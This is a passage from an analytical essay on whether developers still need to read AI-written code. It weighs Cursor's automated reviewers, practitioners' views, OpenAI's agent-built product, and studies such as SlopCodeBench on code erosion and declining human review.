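A mathematical proof that a computer can check would be a more rigorous substitute for reading than a test, because it covers every input within its stated limits, not just the ones somebody tried. But it covers only the property that somebody chose to prove. A sound proof that the shop's software never crashes with a memory error would not stop the parcels from going to the old addresses.

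### Whether Truell contradicted himself

It is easy to accuse Truell of selling in February what he had warned against in December. He had defined vibe coding by whether anyone looks at the code, and most of Cursor's products in 2026 let people leave it unread:

| Product | What it checks or shows | Does a person have to look at the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud agents | Videos, logs and previews of the running program | No, but they can |
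| Bugbot and Autofix | Bugs in a pull request, with repairs | No |
| Security Reviewer | Vulnerabilities, with proposed fixes | No |
| Rollouts | Changes in behavior after release | No |
| Projects | Work that a coordinator has delegated | Closely at first, then less |
| Agents built with the Agent SDK | Whatever the team's policy covers | Only if the policy requires it |
| Graphite | Pull requests, laid out for review | This is what it is for |

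A developer who watches the video, sees that Bugbot flagged no problems and merges the change has not looked at the code, and so is vibe coding by Truell's literal definition.

The defense is that he objected to unchecked code, and Cursor checks it by other means. This fits his record better. He didn't reverse himself in February, because he had already endorsed handing over whole tasks in December, and months before that he had hoped for professional software whose code hardly anyone looks at. The first section's calculation also supports him, because its result is the same whether a person or a machine catches a flaw.

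The trouble with this defense is that most of the tools Cursor describes don't clearly address structure, which is what Truell's image of weak foundations was about. Bugbot looks for bugs, Security Reviewer for vulnerabilities and Rollouts for things that get worse after release, but a badly structured program can be free of all three for a long time. Only kb-reviewer and the design project clearly work on structure, and both enforce rules that people have already recognized. None of the announcements gives a catch rate for structural flaws. Truell is consistent about where he wants programming to go, but some of his customers are probably doing what he warned about, with better protection against bugs than against structural flaws.

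### Whether anyone needs to read AI-written code

By the autumn of 2026 some experienced programmers had given up on reading all the code they generated. Addy Osmani, a software engineer and author, once advised people to review every line. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) now says they don't need to, provided every change gets some review and a person owns the decision to ship it. How much a team can leave unread depends on how hard it is to check the unread code and to undo a failure that the checks missed. On this view a mock-up needs very little reading, as Truell said, and a payment system needs more. Osmani discloses that he helps build a coding tool.

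Osmani cites figures from Anthropic that show how hard automated review is to assess. Engineers there mark less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. That rate is impressive, but it doesn't account for missed flaws, so a reviewer that correctly reported only five flaws out of a hundred would do just as well. Anthropic also estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Osmani points out that most of those bugs got past careful people, but the comparison is unfair to people because it leaves out every bug they caught before release.

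He also doubts that catching bugs was ever the main purpose of review. When Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments in 2013, only 14% were about defects. The others served purposes such as teaching colleagues, sharing context and suggesting better approaches. In another essay, *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani calls the growing gap between how much code exists and how much any human understands "comprehension debt", and warns that it can build up while every test passes. That risk is the best remaining argument for reading code, and it is close to Truell's own complaint on Lenny's Podcast.

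Conor Bronsdon, a podcast host who has worked at several software companies, thinks most engineers should stop reading AI-generated code and build systems to review it instead. In The Enterprise AI Show's summary of his method, agents test their own work and run automated checks based on his plain-language rules. Models from different companies then review the work, because they miss different problems, and Bronsdon is the last reviewer. At least two outside models review anything that involves security. He keeps architecture diagrams for each project to keep track of what the agents build, an attempt to deal with comprehension debt without reading the code. The approach is well designed and relies on the same idea as Cursor's stacked reviewers, but his evidence is mostly his own experience.

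Other developers still read the code. Matteo Collina, who works on the widely used Node.js software, wrote in Adventures in Nodeland's *The Human in the Loop* (2026) that AI now implements many fixes and features, and that he reviews every change. He wrote that in January, but a maintainer of code that so many other programs depend on has good reason to be slow to stop reviewing, since Osmani's second cost is very high for such code.

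Willison (2026) argues more narrowly in *Lenny's Podcast* that typing out code is the only engineering skill that is fading, while deciding what to build, weighing trade-offs and making software fast and secure remain. Willison has trouble imagining someone who isn't technically engaged producing software that is good for other people to use. This doesn't settle whether engineers have to read the code, but it counts against the idea that a series of automated reviewers could replace an engineer.

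The most informative case comes from OpenAI, because people used the product while agents kept extending it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes five months of work on this internal product, in which Codex wrote every line. The team grew from three engineers to seven and merged about 1,500 pull requests, producing around a million lines of code. That averages about 670 lines per pull request. At the reported 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had over 2,300 lines to read daily, more than anyone could read carefully. People were allowed to review the code but didn't have to, and agents did almost all of the reviewing.

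Truell's warning partly came true. The agents copied patterns already in the code, including bad ones, and the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". As the output grew, that wasn't enough, so the engineers turned their preferences into rules that software could enforce. For instance, they divided each part of the product into fixed layers, and an automatic check rejects code that depends on a layer in the wrong direction. Other agents regularly look for code that breaks the rules and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

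These rules address the code's structure directly, which Cursor's bug and security reviewers mostly don't. Lopopolo reports that the strategy has worked well through the product's launch inside OpenAI, and the team estimates that it built the product in about a tenth of the time writing it by hand would have taken. But five months is a short time to test a codebase's foundations, and Lopopolo writes that the team doesn't yet know how the architecture of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years.

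## What independent studies found about AI-written code as projects grow

The independent studies of AI-written code also cover months rather than years, but some follow hundreds of projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked at open-source projects that adopted Cursor itself.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

The researchers found 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025, and used the date the file first appeared as the date of adoption. They matched these with 1,380 projects that never added one but used the same main programming language and had similar activity over the previous six months, then compared how the two groups changed. For example, if warnings from analysis tools doubled in the adopting projects but grew by 50% in the matched ones, the researchers would attribute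 only the difference to Cursor, an increase of about a third (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33).

The number of lines added to projects rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but this gain had disappeared after two months. The problems with the code lasted longer. Warnings from analysis tools, which look for likely faults without running the program, rose by 30% on average. Code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%.

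This only partly resembles Truell's picture of a quick start on weak foundations. Both figures are totals for a whole project, and a project with more code will usually have more warnings and complexity. When He and colleagues allowed for the size of the codebase in a further analysis, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. They also estimate that complexity slows later work, which Truell's argument depends on, but that it would have to roughly triple to cancel out Cursor's speed gain. They think many developers probably became frustrated with the tool and used it less.

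A Cursor configuration file shows that somebody on the project set Cursor up, but not how much code it wrote or whether developers read that code. The researchers point out that teams that save such a file may even review code more carefully than most. The study therefore gives modest support to two of Truell's premises, that AI makes structural mistakes and that later work depends on them, but it can't test what happens when nobody reads the code. If people did read much of this code, complexity rose anyway, which weakens the case for reading as the remedy.

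Most of these projects adopted Cursor before or just as it made its agent the default, so the models were far weaker than those of late 2026. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis for agents that submit whole pull requests, in projects that mostly adopted them around mid-2025. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. In projects with no earlier sign of AI editors, complexity was 21% above the expected level in the month of adoption and about 49% above it five months later, the kind of build-up Truell described. The evidence is weaker for projects that had already used AI editors, because their complexity was significantly raised two months before they adopted agents. Neither study found a clear rise in duplicated code, whereas the SQLite line counts suggest that Cursor's old swarms did duplicate code.

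Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tested the premise that nothing else catches the mistakes. They ran analysis tools on the code before and after each of about 302,600 commits explicitly marked as AI-authored. Depending on the coding assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Of these problems, 22.7% were still in the project's latest version.

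So more than three-quarters of the problems went away, close to the 80% catch rate invented for the first section's calculation. But the problems were mostly "code smells", minor signs of poor quality that a tool can spot in a few lines of code. They would not usually include a decision to store an address in two places. A problem also counts as gone if somebody deleted the code that contained it, and recent problems have had less time to disappear.

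*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, a 2026 study, found that code probably written by AI scored about the same as matched human-written code on structural measures, though other files reused it less. This is some evidence against the idea that AI code is badly structured. But the sample contained only code that people had chosen to put into real projects, so they may already have thrown out the worst of it.

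### Agents that build on their own code

The closest experiment to adding floors is SlopCodeBench, a benchmark by Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*. An agent writes a program and then has to extend it several times as the requirements change. One of the 36 problems is a tool that searches through source code, and it grows like this:

1. The tool finds exact text and simple text patterns in Python files.
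2. It has to handle JavaScript and C++ as well.
3. It has to match the structure of code, not just its text.
4. It gains more precise search rules and can fix what it finds.
5. It has to support Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the first version will have a harder time at steps 2 and 5. At each step, it sees only the new requirements and its own earlier code. It doesn't see later requirements, the tests, or the conversation that produced the code. Nobody reads or repairs the code between steps, so the setup is vibe coding in Truell's sense. The setup also lacks the separate reviewers that Cursor gave its later swarms.

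The researchers measured decay in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions (a function is a named block of code that does one job). To calculate it, they give each function a mass:

mass = C × √L

C is the number of independent paths through the function, which rises with each extra branch, and L is the number of lines. Erosion is the total mass of functions with C above 10 divided by the total mass of all functions.

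Suppose a program has one big function with C = 20 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with C = 4 and 25 lines each. The big function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones together have 10 × 4 × 5 = 200, so erosion is 0.5. If the agent adds a new feature to the big function, taking it to C = 30 and 144 lines, its mass becomes 30 × 12 = 360 and erosion rises to 360/560, or about 0.64.

Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of the attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one attempt, the main function of a program written by Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, with nearly the same block of code repeated for seven settings. Every model failed at least one test on every problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, fully passed 14.8% of the 196 steps. This measure is harsh because the tests from earlier steps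 still apply and one early mistake can spoil every later step. On tests of only each step's core features, the average pass rate fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost of a step more than doubled.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.34 there and 0.68 in the agents' code. It also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, but much more slowly. The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents, because each benchmark step demands a batch of new features, while many of the human projects are well established.

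These results strongly support the premise that agents make structural mistakes when left alone, but give weaker support to the premise that later work suffers from them. In an appendix, the correlation between erosion at one step and the pass rate at the next was −0.018, which is practically zero, and its correlation with the next step's cost was only 0.167. The number of lines in the program predicted cost much better, at 0.502. So the agents' code and results both got worse, but the measured erosion doesn't explain much of the failure. The programs were also getting bigger and had more requirements to satisfy. Erosion may also be a poor measure of weak foundations.

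Telling the agents to write better code gave most models a better starting point, but their code still got worse from step to step. GPT-5.4 was an exception, and its code improved as it went along. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model also fully passed fewer steps (9.2%). Agents can fail to follow a prompt, and the OpenAI team described in the previous section got better results with rules that software enforced.

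Newer models have changed the results less than one might expect. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page included these scores in late November 2026:

| Code written by | Effort setting | Steps fully passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
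| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| People (473 projects) | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra writes code with less padding than the average human project, but it still concentrates complexity in a few large functions. The effort setting seems to matter about as much as the model. Opus 5.5's erosion drops from 0.70 to 0.50 when it thinks for longer, at four times the cost, so spending more may fix some of what looks like an inability to structure code. The leaderboard gives averages over all steps, so it can't show whether the newer models' code decays more slowly. It doesn't list GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2.

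### Whether developers read agents' code

SlopCodeBench shows what can happen when nobody looks at the code. How far this applies to Cursor's professional customers depends on whether they look.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, interviewed them afterwards, and surveyed another 99. Nine of the 13, all working in areas they knew, carefully reviewed every change. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output but didn't necessarily review the code. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain an unfamiliar codebase.

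The title is therefore a little too strong, because those three came close to vibe coding as Truell defines it and were also the least able to judge the code by reading it. The sample is small, and developers are probably more careful when a researcher is watching. The survey respondents, drawn from users of AI-related projects on GitHub, reported changing the agent's code about half the time. All of this took place between August and October 2025, before cloud agents wrote a third of the pull requests that Cursor merged, so developers' habits may have changed since.

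*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work with agents recorded. It classifies 41% of the sessions as vibe coding, meaning that the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, whether or not anyone read it. That share grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of their prompts, about as often in vibe-coding sessions as in others. Presumably some had read the code, while others had only seen the program malfunction.

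Baumann and colleagues also counted security vulnerabilities. The sessions they call vibe coding introduced 0.47 per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything. The kinds of project may differ between the groups, but the fourfold gap between vibe coding and code written entirely by people is hard to dismiss. However, the researchers detected these vulnerabilities with Semgrep, an automatic scanner, so a team could have found them without reading the code.

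### A company where people reviewed less

No study found so far directly compares read and unread code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind the Cursor study, comes closest. The researchers followed a software company with several hundred engineers for 28 months, up to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told the engineers to double their output with AI, and ten months later they had. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

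Human review couldn't keep up, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The rates at which the company undid changes or fixed them soon after merging stayed flat, which suggests that people hadn't been catching many serious bugs that the automated reviewers missed.

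This is the best evidence against the premise that nothing else catches AI's mistakes, and it covers stronger models than the studies of open-source projects do. But He and colleagues warn that their measures don't capture maintainability, and a structural flaw may cause no trouble in its first week or two. The models also improved while review declined, which could have hidden some of the harm from reduced review. The researchers cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble later extending code written with AI's help than extending other code, but it studied people working with AI, not agents working alone.

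*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many objections that had to be resolved before merging as human-written changes did, but developers reversed them less often after merging. Reviewers may have already removed the problems, although some objections could have been about style rather than flaws. Memory use also grew more in functions with a lot of AI-written code, rising 36% above its starting level compared with 25% in human-written functions. This kind of increase is gradual and doesn't lead anyone to reverse a change.

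*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, rates the evidence on both short-term and long-term maintainability as weak. It also finds that many safeguards that seem to work were tested only as part of a larger tool, so the effect of human review or any other single check remains uncertain. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (September 2026) sets out a plan to measure whether technical debt builds up faster in agent-written code from one release to the next.
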